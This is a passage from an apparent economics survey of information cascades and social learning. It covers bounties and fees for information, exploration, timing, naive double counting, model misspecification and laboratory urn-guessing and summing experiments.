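Stronger rewards have no further effect on what the group learns, but rewards above about 0.88 make some people choose an action they believe is wrong. At k = 2, the group's belief favours the true state 94 percent of the time, but only 69 percent of choices are correct.

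If the price of signals is fixed, people always stop buying them eventually, whatever the reward. If the price falls towards zero and k is at least 1, the group is certain to learn the truth, even when all signals are equally weak. So rewards of this kind can replace the strong, cheap signals that Ali's theorem requires for a choice between two actions.

Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, study a bounty for public proof. Firms that own the same type of machine decide in turn whether to replace it. Each has a private signal about whether the design is faulty and can also pay for a test. The test proves the fault half the time when there is one, and never finds a fault in a sound design. Everyone sees who ran a test and what the result was.

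Suppose that signals are right 75 percent of the time, a test costs 0.7 and proof earns a bounty of 2. Without tests, the firms end up keeping a faulty machine 7.7 percent of the time and replacing a sound one 30.8 percent of the time. With tests and the bounty, they never settle on replacing a sound machine, because once replacement is popular, any firm whose signal indicates a fault finds the bounty worth pursuing. They keep a faulty machine more often, 14.2 percent of the time, but if faulty and sound designs are equally common, the total error falls from 19.2 to 7.1 percent.

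Firms keep faulty machines more often with the bounty because tests can miss faults. Without the bounty, a first firm with a signal that its machine is faulty replaces the machine, and every later firm copies it. With the bounty, the first firm tests first. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a fault drops from 75 to 60 percent, and two contrary signals are then enough for later firms to give up on replacement.

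A larger bounty can also make this error more likely. In another of their examples, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the chance of keeping a faulty machine from 1/9 to 1/8, but removes the 1/9 chance of replacing a sound one, so the average error falls. A regulator who mainly wants to keep faulty machines out of use might still prefer the smaller bounty.

### When a fee for watching others helps

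People rely more on the crowd when they have to pay for private signals. A fee for observing the crowd reduces that reliance and can improve decisions.

Suppose that signals in the simple binary model are free again and right 70 percent of the time, but seeing all earlier choices costs 0.15. Person 2 would learn too little from one earlier choice to justify the cost. Six earlier choices would raise a person's accuracy from 70 to 87.4 percent, so person 7 is the first to look. The first six rely on their own signals without anyone telling them to. Late deciders are right 90.1 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent when looking is free.

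Song (2016), in *Social learning with endogenous observation*, analysed a model in which people's private signals vary in strength. If seeing earlier choices costs a fee c, people whose own signals make them more than 1 − c sure don't look, even if looking would reveal the truth. Their choices keep adding fresh evidence, so people who do pay are eventually almost always right. Song proved that this happens only if the number of earlier choices the fee lets people see grows without limit. Seeing only the latest choice isn't enough, because whoever made it may have followed a misleading signal without looking.

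Suppose private beliefs are spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent. If looking is free, the crowd settles on the right action 90 percent of the time. With a fee of 0.15, one person in eight never looks and chooses wrongly an eighth of the time, while the others eventually make almost no mistakes. Overall, 98.4 percent of late decisions are correct.

These late deciders are still worse off after paying the fee, with an average payoff of 0.85 instead of 0.9. To keep the most confident people from ever looking, the fee has to be above 0.1, which is the most anyone could gain by improving on 90 percent. The group gains only if the fee goes to somebody in it, such as the owner of a review site, and isn't lost as time and effort.

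*Social Learning through Endogenous Information Acquisition* reports a laboratory test in which a small fee for seeing earlier decisions improved choices, as the theory predicts. But participants often did worse when they paid to see them, partly because they tended to conform.

### Leaving an option untried

In Bala and Goyal's example, farmers see some of one another's harvests but never return to the better crop, because nobody plants it and so no new harvest can change their minds. Trying a doubtful option mainly benefits others, which economists call the exploration externality.

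In *Taking the road less traveled by*, Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011) studied groups that see both past choices and their payoffs. Bikhchandani and colleagues take an example from that work in which option a pays either 1 or −1 and option b pays either 2 or −2. The four combinations are equally likely, and one trial of an option reveals its payoff to everyone.

Suppose everyone in such a group also has a private signal about each option, right 70 percent of the time. Person 1 chooses option b if the signal about it is favourable and option a if it is unfavourable. Suppose person 1 chooses option a and it pays 1. Person 2 infers that person 1's signal about option b was unfavourable. Even if person 2's own signal about option b is favourable, the two signals cancel, so option b has an expected payoff of 0. Person 2 therefore chooses option a, which is certain to pay 1, and so does everyone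 after.

If both options are good, this happens 30 percent of the time, and everybody then receives 1 forever when they could have received 2. A person with a favourable signal about b would lose 1 on average by trying it. Each later person would gain 0.5 on average, because there is an even chance that b pays 2. Three successors would therefore be enough to justify the trial. Recommender systems can create value by sending some users to such options.

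Groups can even get stuck with an option they know to be bad. Suppose a pays −1, but the first three people all have unfavourable signals about b. The chance that b is good is then 7 percent, and a single favourable signal raises it only to 16 percent, so everyone prefers a certain loss of 1 to a probable loss of 2. If b is good, this happens 2.7 percent of the time.

The simple example assumes that one trial reveals an option's value. Cao and colleagues found that if payoffs also depend on luck, a run of bad results can break a cascade without any outside news. But the group may still settle on the worse option after trying both many times.

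Seeing results can also lower welfare, because it may start a cascade sooner. In the example above, if nobody could see a's payoff of 1, a second person with a favourable signal about b and an unfavourable one about a would try b. If everyone can see the payoff, that person chooses a, and later people don't learn what the signals were.

Talking doesn't remove the problem if it takes any effort. In *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, an earlier version of the same work, Cao and Hirshleifer (2002) let each person learn everything the previous person knew by making some effort to ask. However small the effort, somebody eventually becomes confident enough to copy without asking. That person then has less to pass on, so later people can no longer learn everything earlier people knew.

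### Waiting for somebody else to go first

If trying something new mainly helps those who come later, people would rather come later. The earlier models fix the order in which people act, so no one can wait. When people can choose when to act, they may all wait for one another.

Chamley and Gale modelled this in 1994, and Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the model in their survey. Some people receive an opportunity to invest, and more people receive one when conditions are good, so having an opportunity is a favourable sign. It is the only information anyone has at the start. Those with an opportunity can invest whenever they like, and everyone sees who has invested.

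In an example with two firms, both get an opportunity to invest if the market is good, but only one does if it is bad. Good and bad markets are equally likely, so a firm with the opportunity thinks the market is good with probability 2/3. Investing pays 1 in a good market and −1 in a bad one, so investing at once is worth 1/3 on average. A payoff one period later is worth 90 percent as much as an immediate one.

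If firms always invested at once, a firm would do better to wait one period and see whether another invested, but if firms always waited, a firm would learn nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, each firm invests at once with a probability of 56 percent, at which firms are indifferent between investing and waiting. If neither invests, each takes this as bad news, lowers its estimate of the probability that the market is good to 47 percent, and gives up. This happens in 20 percent of good markets, even though both firms would have made a profit.

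The firms also gain nothing from being able to wait. Because they are indifferent between acting now and waiting, their expected payoff is 1/3, the same as if they had to decide immediately. If they could tell each other that they had the opportunity, their expected payoff would be 2/3. More patient firms do no better, because they also hold back more often.

Waiting can also end in a rush. In a 1997 model by Zhang, which the same survey describes, people's signals differ in accuracy and nobody knows how accurate anyone else's are. Better-informed people gain less from waiting, so they act sooner. Nobody acts until the best-informed person, the fashion leader, makes a choice, and then everyone else immediately copies it.

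If a hundred people have accuracies spread evenly between 50 and 90 percent, the best-informed person is right about 89.6 percent of the time, and everyone else ends up right equally often. If they pooled their signals, they would almost never be wrong. The delay also leaves them worse off.

Other assumptions about timing change the result. According to the survey, Chamley found in 2004 that people don't systematically invest too little if everybody can invest and has a direct signal about the market. Gul and Lundholm showed in 1995 that two people may act at nearly the same time even when their actions fully reveal what they know. A sudden rush is therefore not proof of a cascade, although Bikhchandani and colleagues think cascades explain such rushes better.

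### When the truth can change

If the right action may change, somebody has to keep checking. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) ask how well a large population does this when the state has a small chance of switching in each period. Each person sees a few past actions and can then buy a signal about the current state.

Suppose a signal costs 0.1 and reveals the state exactly. Someone who can't watch others would buy it and get a net payoff of 0.9. Lévy and colleagues found that people who can watch others do no better on average, even if the state almost never changes.

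When the state changes rarely, most people take the same action at any given time, so most people see a unanimous sample. If that consensus were right more than 90 percent of the time, nobody who saw a unanimous sample would find it worth checking. The population would then keep taking the old action for so long after a change in the state that the consensus couldn't be that reliable. If the consensus were right less than 90 percent of the time, everyone would check and it would quickly become more reliable. Its reliability therefore settles at 90 percent, where people are indifferent between checking and following the consensus.

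Rarer changes don't reduce the share of time the population spends on an outdated consensus, because people take proportionally longer to react. If the state changes once every 1,000 periods on average, the old consensus lasts for roughly 100 periods after each change. If it changes once every million periods, the old consensus lasts for about 100,000. Once enough people have switched, the rest follow very quickly.

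Banerjee and Fudenberg's populations learn the truth from samples of just two people when the state is fixed. If the state can change, seeing two actions is no better than seeing one and may be worse.

More accurate signals can make matters worse. People who check an exact signal all get the same answer, so nobody dissents while the consensus is right, and others can infer little from unanimity about whether anyone has checked lately. When signals are less accurate, some people who check make mistakes, and the resulting disagreement prompts others to check. Samples that include older actions also help, because the people in them are less likely to have all copied the same consensus. As changes become rare, the population comes close to the best possible outcome only if signals are free and unbounded.

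A planner who could tell everyone how to behave would do much better. Selfish people stop checking once the consensus is reliable enough for their own purposes, even though one person's check could alert everyone who comes later. The planner can have a tiny share of people keep checking past that point. If one person in a thousand did so, the checking itself would reduce the average payoff by 0.0001. Lévy and colleagues proved that when the state changes rarely enough, a negligible share of people checking can keep the consensus right almost all the time, so the average payoff is close to 1 instead of 0.9.

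## Whether errors of reasoning make the collective outcome better or worse

Rational people copy one another too soon because they ignore how much their own signals would help those who come later. An error of reasoning might therefore help the group if it leads people to reveal their signals, as happens when they trust those signals too much. But people who read too much into the crowd's behavior hide their signals sooner and may become certain of something false. Laboratory experiments have found both errors.

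### Overconfident entrepreneurs

Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, studied groups that include some overconfident people, whom they call entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs ignore the herd, so their actions reveal their private information to everyone who decides after them. In the model, they also make more mistakes and die more often.

Suppose that some people in the simple binary model always follow their own signals, which are right 70 percent of the time, and that everybody knows who they are. In a line of 1,000 people, the average number of mistakes is lowest when about 5 percent behave this way, falling from 156 to about 32. The people who always follow their own signals are wrong 30 percent of the time, and everybody else is wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

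More entrepreneurs would do harm. If half of the line were entrepreneurs, the people in it would make about 152 mistakes, hardly fewer than with none. The best share is smaller in a larger group, because the same few dissenters inform more people. In a line of 10,000 it is about 1.6 percent. Bernardo and Welch found that the best share depends on the size of the group, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate people's signals are.

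"On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs" (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) explains why overconfidence persists. Overconfident people, whom the paper calls entrepreneurs, fail more often, but groups that include some of them do better because entrepreneurs act on their own signals and so reveal them to others. In the long run the two effects balance. Entrepreneurs need no reward for revealing their signals, because they don't think they are giving anything up.

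### Thinking slightly too little of other people's information

People can also rely too much on their own signals if they judge those signals correctly but underrate everyone else's. Arieli and colleagues call this condescension and prove that a mild form can make learning efficient in settings where rational people learn inefficiently.

Their result concerns the unbounded signals described earlier by an exponent α, which is higher when strong signals are rarer and has to be below 1 for rational people to learn efficiently. Suppose that everyone thinks the exponent for other people's signals is α̃. If α̃ is greater than α, people are condescending. Learning is then efficient if

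$$0<\tilde\alpha-\alpha<1.$$

If α̃ is less than α, or exceeds it by 1 or more, the crowd doesn't reliably learn the truth at all.

The reason lies in how quickly confidence builds during a run of identical actions. After n of them, people think the probability that the run is wrong is roughly

$$n^{-1/\tilde\alpha}.$$

The next person breaks the run only with a private signal strong enough to outweigh that confidence. The true chance of such a signal is proportional to the following amounts:

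$$n^{-\alpha/\tilde\alpha}\ \text{ if the run is wrong},\qquad n^{-(\alpha+1)/\tilde\alpha}\ \text{ if it is right}.$$

A run can last forever only if these chances have a finite sum, which requires the power of 1/n to be greater than 1. Condescending people gain confidence more slowly, so both kinds of run become easier to break. The table shows the results for uniform private beliefs, where α = 1.

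| What people think α is | Chance that the nth person breaks a wrong run | Chance that the nth person breaks a correct run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | A wrong herd may last forever |
| 1 (the truth) | 1/n | 1/n² | The crowd learns, but the average number of mistakes is infinite |
| 3/2 | 1/n^(2/3) | 1/n^(4/3) | The average number of mistakes is finite |
| 2 | 1/√n | 1/n | No herd lasts, right or wrong |

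In the last row, the crowd always eventually returns to the wrong action, although the average number of people before the first correct choice is finite.

Mild condescension is a larger error than it sounds. In the third row, if people have in mind the standard family of distributions to which uniform beliefs belong, they think that signals justifying 99 percent confidence are about six times as rare as they are, and signals justifying 99.99 percent about sixty times as rare. Any α̃ slightly above 1 would also produce this row's outcome, so the error can be smaller. But it always grows without limit for the strongest signals, and the crowd needs those signals to escape a wrong run.

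Each condescending person would do better by correcting the error if everyone else kept making it. The result also shows only that the total number of mistakes is finite, not how many mistakes a group of a thousand would avoid. It doesn't cover signals that follow a bell curve, whose tails are too thin, and it assumes everyone has the same misperception.

With signals of this kind, mild condescension can make learning efficient where it would be inefficient among rational people. A planner who could dictate people's behaviour could reproduce this effect, but Brandl and colleagues proved that no planner could do so through incentives with a finite budget.

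People may also have a good reason to rely more on their own signals. If tastes differ, what someone else liked is weaker evidence of what suits you, so you follow your own impression more often and your choice reveals it. Later people benefit just as they would if you had relied on your own signal by mistake.

### Counting the same evidence again and again

The opposite error is to treat every earlier choice as independent evidence. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled people who realise that others act on private signals but overlook that those others also learned from the people before them. If a hundred people in a row walk into a restaurant, naive observers treat their choices as a hundred independent recommendations.

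In the simple binary model, naive people behave just like rational ones but hold very different beliefs. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) contrasts the rational social belief, which stops changing once a cascade starts, with the naive one, which keeps changing with every action. If signals are 70 percent accurate and indifferent people follow their own signals, ten adoptions in a row justify 84.5 percent confidence, but naive people are 99.98 percent confident.

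Cascades among naive people are therefore less fragile than those among rational people. After ten adoptions, a public disclosure must provide as much evidence as nine private signals before the next naive person's own signal affects their choice again. Among rational people, it needs to provide only as much as one. After a hundred adoptions, naive people would need the equivalent of 99.

Naive people can also herd on the wrong answer in settings where rational people never would. In Eyster and Rabin's model, signals can have any strength and people can choose any number between 0 and 1, so each choice reveals exactly how likely that person thinks H is. Rational people learn the truth quickly in this setting because each person can combine the previous person's belief with their own signal.

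Naive people add up everybody's beliefs instead. Person 2 correctly combines two signals. Person 3 adds person 1's belief, person 2's belief and their own signal, and so counts person 1's signal twice. Person 4 counts it four times: once from person 1, once from person 2 and twice from person 3. If λᵢ is the log-odds from person i's own signal, person t's belief has log-odds

$$\lambda_t+\sum_{i<t}2^{\,t-1-i}\lambda_i.$$

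The first signal has as much weight as all the later ones combined. If person 1's signal favours L and each of the next 99 favours H just as strongly, the hundredth person thinks H and L are equally likely.

If the first two signals are misleading, the correct ones that follow cannot change the outcome. In this table the state is H, and each signal is as strong as one with an accuracy of 0.7.

| Person | Signal favours | Rational belief in H | Naive belief in H |
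|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | L | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 3 | H | 30% | 15.5% |
| 4 | H | 50% | 3.3% |
| 5 | H | 70% | 0.1% |
| 6 | H | 84.5% | about 1 in 770,000 |

Eight of the first ten signals favour H, so a rational tenth person is 99.4 percent sure that H is true. A naive tenth person thinks the evidence favours L by 256 signals.

Eyster and Rabin simulated this process with the unbounded signals whose densities are 2s and 2 − 2s. By the tenth person, 11 percent of naive people gave the true state less than a 5 percent chance, compared with 0.2 percent of rational people. They also proved that naive beliefs always end in certainty, whether right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026), in an *E-comment* on their paper, found a gap in that proof and closed it without changing the conclusion.

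A rational crowd that is 99 percent confident is wrong only about one time in a hundred, so rational herding can't explain why a society would often hold a false belief with great conviction, though naive herding can explain it.

Naive people may even be worse off for watching others, which on average never happens to rational people. Suppose the loss is the fourth power of the distance between a person's choice and the truth, which penalizes large mistakes heavily. Someone who knows nothing can choose 1/2 and lose 1/16. In the simulated example, naive people end up certain of the wrong answer about one time in nine and then lose 1, so their average loss is about 1/9. If the loss is instead the square of the distance, the person who knows nothing loses 1/4, which is more than the naive people's average loss.

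New signals may not correct naive people's errors. Eyster and Rabin considered three people who take turns forever and get a new signal each time. Each would learn the truth alone, but together they may all become certain of the wrong answer if they are naive, because they end up giving each signal about 1.6 times the weight of the next one.

Seeing fewer earlier choices can help naive people. If they see only the choice made immediately before theirs, they do exactly as well as rational people, because they have nothing to count twice. Denser networks make double counting worse. In the laboratory test in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), misleading early signals did more harm to later people when the network was denser. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* finds that naive people do not pool their information perfectly, however large the network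 is.

People who underrate what others know can still double count, giving the earliest signals far too much weight relative to later ones. Eyster and Rabin describe people who underrate others so much that they never become more than 90 percent sure of the truth. If these people are also naive, they sometimes become 90 percent sure of the wrong answer. So it matters how people weight one another's signals as well as their own.

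### Persuasion by repetition

In 2003, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel described a related error they called persuasion bias, in which people who talk repeatedly to the same friends treat what they hear each time as new information.

Suppose that Ann and Carol each talk only to Bob, and that all three start with equally reliable estimates of a quantity. In every round, each person averages their own latest estimate with those they hear. After one round, Bob has the average of all three original estimates, which is the best anyone could do. In the next round, Ann and Carol report estimates that already include Bob's, but he treats them as new information and so counts his own original estimate again. The three eventually agree on a weighted average that gives Bob's original estimate 3/7 of the weight and the others' 2/7 each.

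Persuasion bias explains why people might use the averaging rule that Golub and Jackson studied. Averaging makes sense in the first round, when every estimate is new, but it is a mistake to keep using the same weights afterwards.

Eyster and Rabin point out that if everyone has seen the same public report and acts on it, somebody who finds repetition itself persuasive would grow more confident. The naive people in their model would not, because they understand that the others are only responding to the report.

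### When to do the opposite of what others did

To avoid double counting, a rational person sometimes has to treat someone's earlier choice of an option as evidence against that option. Economists call this anti-imitation, and it already appeared in Acemoglu and colleagues' example of eight people.

Eyster and Rabin (2009) went further in *Rational and Naive Herding*, giving examples in which a rational person goes against both their own signal and everyone else's opinion. Suppose that people state exactly how likely they think H is. Person 1 has strong evidence and says 93 percent. Persons 2, 3 and 4 each see only person 1's statement and say 70 percent. Person 5 sees all four statements and has a signal for H that is right 70 percent of the time.

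Every statement favours H, and so does person 5's own signal. But persons 2, 3 and 4 had heard person 1 say 93 percent, and would have said the same if their own signals had been neutral. Each gave a lower figure, so each must have had evidence for L, worth two signals with an accuracy of 0.7. Person 1's evidence was worth three signals for H, so the total is three for H and six for L. Person 5's signal reduces the lead for L to two, so person 5 should think H only 15.5 percent likely. A naive person would be 99.7 percent sure of H.

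According to Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022), Eyster and Rabin had shown by 2014 that rational people should imitate only to a limited extent in virtually all settings, and should often anti-imitate, because earlier imitation makes group behaviour so redundant. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin add that it seems unrealistic to expect people to discount this redundancy fully when all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, share or drug.

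People who don't know the order of earlier choices may also benefit from following a minority. In a 2009 model by Callander and Hörner, some people are better informed than others. Someone who sees three diners in one restaurant and one in another might conclude that the lone diner came last and knew something the others didn't.

### Misjudging how many people are copying

Whether a person counts too much or too little evidence depends on how many others they think are copying. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, studied a model in which some people see all earlier actions, while the rest see only their own signals and follow them. Nobody can tell who is who, and those who see earlier actions may overestimate or underestimate how many others do.

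Suppose 10 percent of people see only their own signals, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. Then 3 percent of all people dissent from a correct herd and 7 percent from a wrong one, so anyone who knows these figures can tell from the share of dissenters whether the herd is correct, as with Peres and colleagues' independent people.

Now suppose that people think 20 percent of others act only on their own signals. They expect 6 percent to dissent from a correct herd and 14 percent from a wrong one. When the herd is wrong, they see 7 percent dissent, which is much closer to what they expect from a correct herd, so they grow more confident in their mistake.

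If people think that only 4 percent of others act on their own signals, they expect 1.2 percent to dissent from a correct herd and 2.8 percent from a wrong one. In fact, 3 percent dissent from a correct herd, so they mistake it for a wrong one and abandon it. They eventually abandon any other herd too.

In general, let û be the share of people who are thought to act only on their own signals, and D the share who actually dissent during a herd. Confidence in the herd grows in the long run if

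$$(1-D)\log\frac{1-(1-p)\hat u}{1-p\hat u}>D\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Applying this to correct and wrong herds gives the limits in the table, for a signal accuracy of 0.7.

| True share who act only on their own signals | No herd lasts if people think the share is below | A wrong herd may last forever if people think it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 72% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 0.64% | 1.48% |

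Between the two limits, everyone who sees earlier actions eventually chooses correctly. Some error is therefore harmless, but when nearly everyone is copying, a difference of half a percentage point can decide the outcome. If more than 71 percent of people act only on their own signals, no overestimate of that share can keep a wrong herd going, because there is enough new evidence that even people who count every action as independent learn the truth.

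The direction of the error also determines how a health authority should respond to, for example, parents who refuse vaccines because other parents do. If parents are rational, the timing of public information makes no difference to the long-run outcome. If they underestimate how many others are copying, the authority should respond at once, because each refusal strengthens the belief against vaccinating and a late response has to be stronger. A short campaign may be enough if it comes early. If parents overestimate how many others are copying, the authority has to keep informing them, because even a herd that has made the right choice breaks up once the information stops.

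### Small mistakes about other people's tastes

Small errors do little harm in Bohren's model, but they can do serious harm in the model in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, by Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020). There, people's choices depend on their tastes as well as on what they know, and people may be slightly wrong about how tastes vary in the population. Even an arbitrarily small mistake of this kind can make everyone certain of the same conclusion, whether or not it is true.

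Suppose people buy a product if its quality plus their own taste for it is above zero. Tastes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but everyone thinks the average is 0.1. Suppose also that the true quality is 0 and everyone has learned this. Half of them buy, but they expected 54 percent to, so each concludes that the others know something bad about the product and that its quality is really −0.1.

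Now only 46 percent buy, so people infer a quality of −0.2. Each drop in sales seems to confirm that the product is worse than they thought, although sales fell only because they had lowered their opinion of it. This continues until they are certain that the quality is as low as possible. If they had underestimated how much others like the product, the same process would have convinced them that its quality was as high as possible.

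In Bohren's model, people only have to tell two states apart, and these imply very different amounts of dissent, so a slight error can't make one look like the other. In the other model, quality can take any value, and neighbouring values imply almost the same sales, so a slight error is enough to move everybody from one to the next. The fewer the possible values, the larger the error has to be before learning breaks down. But even with only two states, any error about how rare the strongest signals are, however small, can change the outcome for Arieli and colleagues' condescending and overtrusting crowds.

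## What experiments and field data show

In a laboratory, economists can set the correct answer, give participants signals about it and record every choice. They can then count how many people chose wrongly and calculate how many would have done so if everyone had pooled their signals. Field researchers usually see people's actions and little else, so their studies can show that people imitate one another, but rarely whether the group would have done better by sharing its information.

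### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the simple binary model into a guessing game. Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenter was using. Two thirds of the balls in one urn were one colour, and two thirds of the balls in the other were a second colour. Each participant privately saw one ball, a signal that was right two thirds of the time. They guessed in turn, seeing the earlier guesses but not the earlier balls, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which early guesses made it rational to ignore one's own ball.

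People will therefore go against their own evidence even when they gain nothing by matching others. The game is less useful for finding out how they reason, because naive people act like rational ones in the simple binary model, so the game can't detect double counting.

The lines were also short, with six people each. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, reanalyzed 45 of them. In 64 percent, a cascade had formed and was still unbroken at the sixth guess, and in 27 percent at least one cascade had broken. Participants went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their ball contradicted it, but only about 5 percent of the time when their ball agreed with it. In the theory, no one goes against a cascade in either case.

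### Longer lines

Goeree and colleagues therefore ran the game with lines of 20 and 40 students from Caltech and UCLA. Each urn had nine balls. In some sessions five balls had the majority colour, which makes a signal 56 percent accurate, and in others six did. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. The students made 8,760 guesses in 322 lines.

A cascade here begins when one urn is ahead by two informative guesses, and it breaks when somebody guesses the other urn. A cascade's length is the number of people who followed it.

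| Signal accuracy | People in line | Lines | Lines with a cascade that never broke | Average cascades per line | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

According to the theory, almost every line should contain exactly one cascade, and it should last to the end. That happened in 25 of the 322 lines. The theory's predictions are more accurate when signals are strong. In one extra session where signals were 75 percent accurate, 28 of 30 lines had a cascade that never broke.

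The breaks were useful to later people because in 84 percent of them, the person's own ball contradicted the cascade. The next person could treat the break as evidence, and about three quarters of the guesses made right after a break matched the guesser's own ball. People in the line behaved a little like the independent people in Peres and colleagues' model, whose dissent lets others find out whether a cascade is wrong.

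Wrong cascades were also more fragile than correct ones. With 40 people and the stronger signals, correct cascades lasted for 8.3 people on average and wrong ones for 5.5. When a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6 percent of the time, while a broken wrong cascade was followed by a correct one more than 21 percent of the time. Still, nearly four out of five wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong urn, so self-correction was slow.

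### Mistakes that carry information

To explain this pattern, Goeree and colleagues assumed that people make mistakes, that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and that everybody knows this. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. If π is the probability that a person gives to one of the urns, they guess that urn with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2\pi)}}.$$

The parameter λ measures how strongly people respond to what they stand to gain, and its estimated value from all 322 lines is 4.23. At that value, someone who is 55 percent sure of an urn guesses it 60 percent of the time, someone who is 70 percent sure guesses it 84 percent of the time, and someone who is 99 percent sure guesses it 98 percent of the time.

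In this model every action reveals some information, because a person with a contrary signal is always a little more likely to dissent. The social belief therefore converges to the truth, however weak the signals are. People still make occasional careless mistakes, but at the estimated λ they are projected to end up choosing correctly 99 percent of the time in an endless line. In lines of 20 or 40 people, the mistakes did more harm than good among those early in the line, and the extra information outweighed the harm only later.

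The model fits much better if it also assumes that people give their own signal too much weight. They are estimated to treat it as about two and a half signals. Among participants for whom the two urns should have seemed equally likely, 85 percent chose the urn their own ball suggested.

The simple binary model gives a rough estimate of how much this extra weight helps. If people make no other mistakes, it makes them join a cascade at a lead of three instead of two. With 40 people and an accuracy of two thirds, the average number of wrong guesses falls from 8.5 to 6.0, though it would average at most 4 if all signals were public. With an accuracy of 56 percent, it falls only from 15.8 to 14.5. Moderately overtrusting one's own signal therefore recovers a fair part of the loss, but it helps least where signals are weak and the loss is greatest.

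### What people lose by not following

People who put too much weight on their own signal help those who choose later but do worse themselves. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) tried to measure this loss by combining data from 13 experiments based on the simple binary model. The combined data contained enough decisions to group people who had faced the same situation, see how often their own signals were wrong, and work out which choice would have paid the most.

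Participants usually failed to follow others when doing so would have earned them the most. In Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, they earned 53 percent of what they could have earned in those situations, barely more than random guessing would have earned them. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would do so at anything better than even odds.

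This threshold matters in the urn game when each ball points to the correct urn two thirds of the time. Suppose the first two people follow their own balls and guess the same urn, and the third draws a ball that points to the other one. The odds that the third person's ball is wrong are then exactly 2 to 1, so the average participant would be undecided at the point where the theory says a cascade begins.

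The size of this bias is in dispute. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on Weizsäcker's article, objects to how that article calculated which choice pays best. If a situation came up twelve times and people's own signals happened to be wrong in seven, the method counts it as one in which people should have followed others, even if the true chance of a wrong signal was below one half. People who rightly trusted their own signals are then counted as mistaken. In four experimental treatments, the method even implied that the first person should act against their own signal.

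Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated what people would do if they rarely made mistakes and understood exactly how much information the earlier choices contained. When these hypothetical people should have followed others, they made the best choice 88 percent of the time, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at only 61 percent.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a similar set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. They used the actual signal accuracies, which the experimenters had announced, and estimated only people's behavior from the data.

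| | Weizsäcker's method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice made when it was to follow others | 44% | 60% |
| Odds at which people go against their own signal | about 2 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |

With the corrected method, participants earned 87 percent of the possible amount when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signals. They earned this much despite missing the best choice 40 percent of the time because many of their mistakes came when the two choices were almost equally good. The data still reject the hypothesis that people judged the information in others' choices correctly.

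Practice may remove much of the remaining bias. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention their own experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions in a single game, in which participants had met many different situations and almost stopped favouring their own signals. If practice has this effect, later people may get the least protection from the bias in experienced groups, such as doctors who face the same kind of choice every week.

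These figures leave out the information externality, so a group whose members all earned 100 percent of what they individually could might well earn less in total.

### Adding up the same evidence

An experiment can detect double counting only if double counting changes how people behave. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) uses a task where it does, and which requires no knowledge of probability. Each participant privately saw a positive or negative whole number and had to enter the sum of that number and the numbers of everyone who had moved earlier. Participants could see the earlier entries but not the numbers behind them, and they earned more the closer their entry was to the correct sum.

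When people move one at a time, the latest entry already includes every earlier number, so a rational person only needs to add their own number to it and ignore the earlier entries. About 75 percent of participants did this. Most of the others erred toward counting earlier numbers more than once.

This minority's exaggeration spread because people who add their number to the latest entry assume that the person before them got it right. When an entry was already too extreme, the 75 percent passed the exaggeration on. Participants would have earned more if they had moved the figure they took from others 31 percent closer to zero. They still gained from watching one another, earning 76 percent of the maximum, compared with 71 percent if they had ignored everybody else.

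In a second version, four people moved at the same time. Let E₁ be the sum of the four entries in the first period, E₂ the sum in the second, and so on. Everyone in the second period should add E₁ to their own number. The four second-period entries then each contain all the first-period numbers, so E₂ counts those numbers four times. In the third period, a rational person therefore has to add

$$E_2-3E_1$$

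to their own number, and in the fourth period

$$E_3-3E_2+9E_1.$$

The minus signs mean that participants must treat some earlier entries as a reason to enter a lower number, which is the anti-imitation that Eyster and Rabin describe. If participants instead add up all the earlier entries they see, the first period's numbers soon outweigh everything else.

| Period | Correct weight on the first period's numbers | Weight if people add up every earlier entry |
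|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 125 |
| 6 | 1 | 625 |

Few participants did this fully, but many did it in part. Eyster and colleagues estimated ten of the weights that later participants implicitly gave to earlier numbers. Each weight should have been 1, but nine ranged from 3.0 to 19.6. Most games ended with entries about ten times too far from zero.

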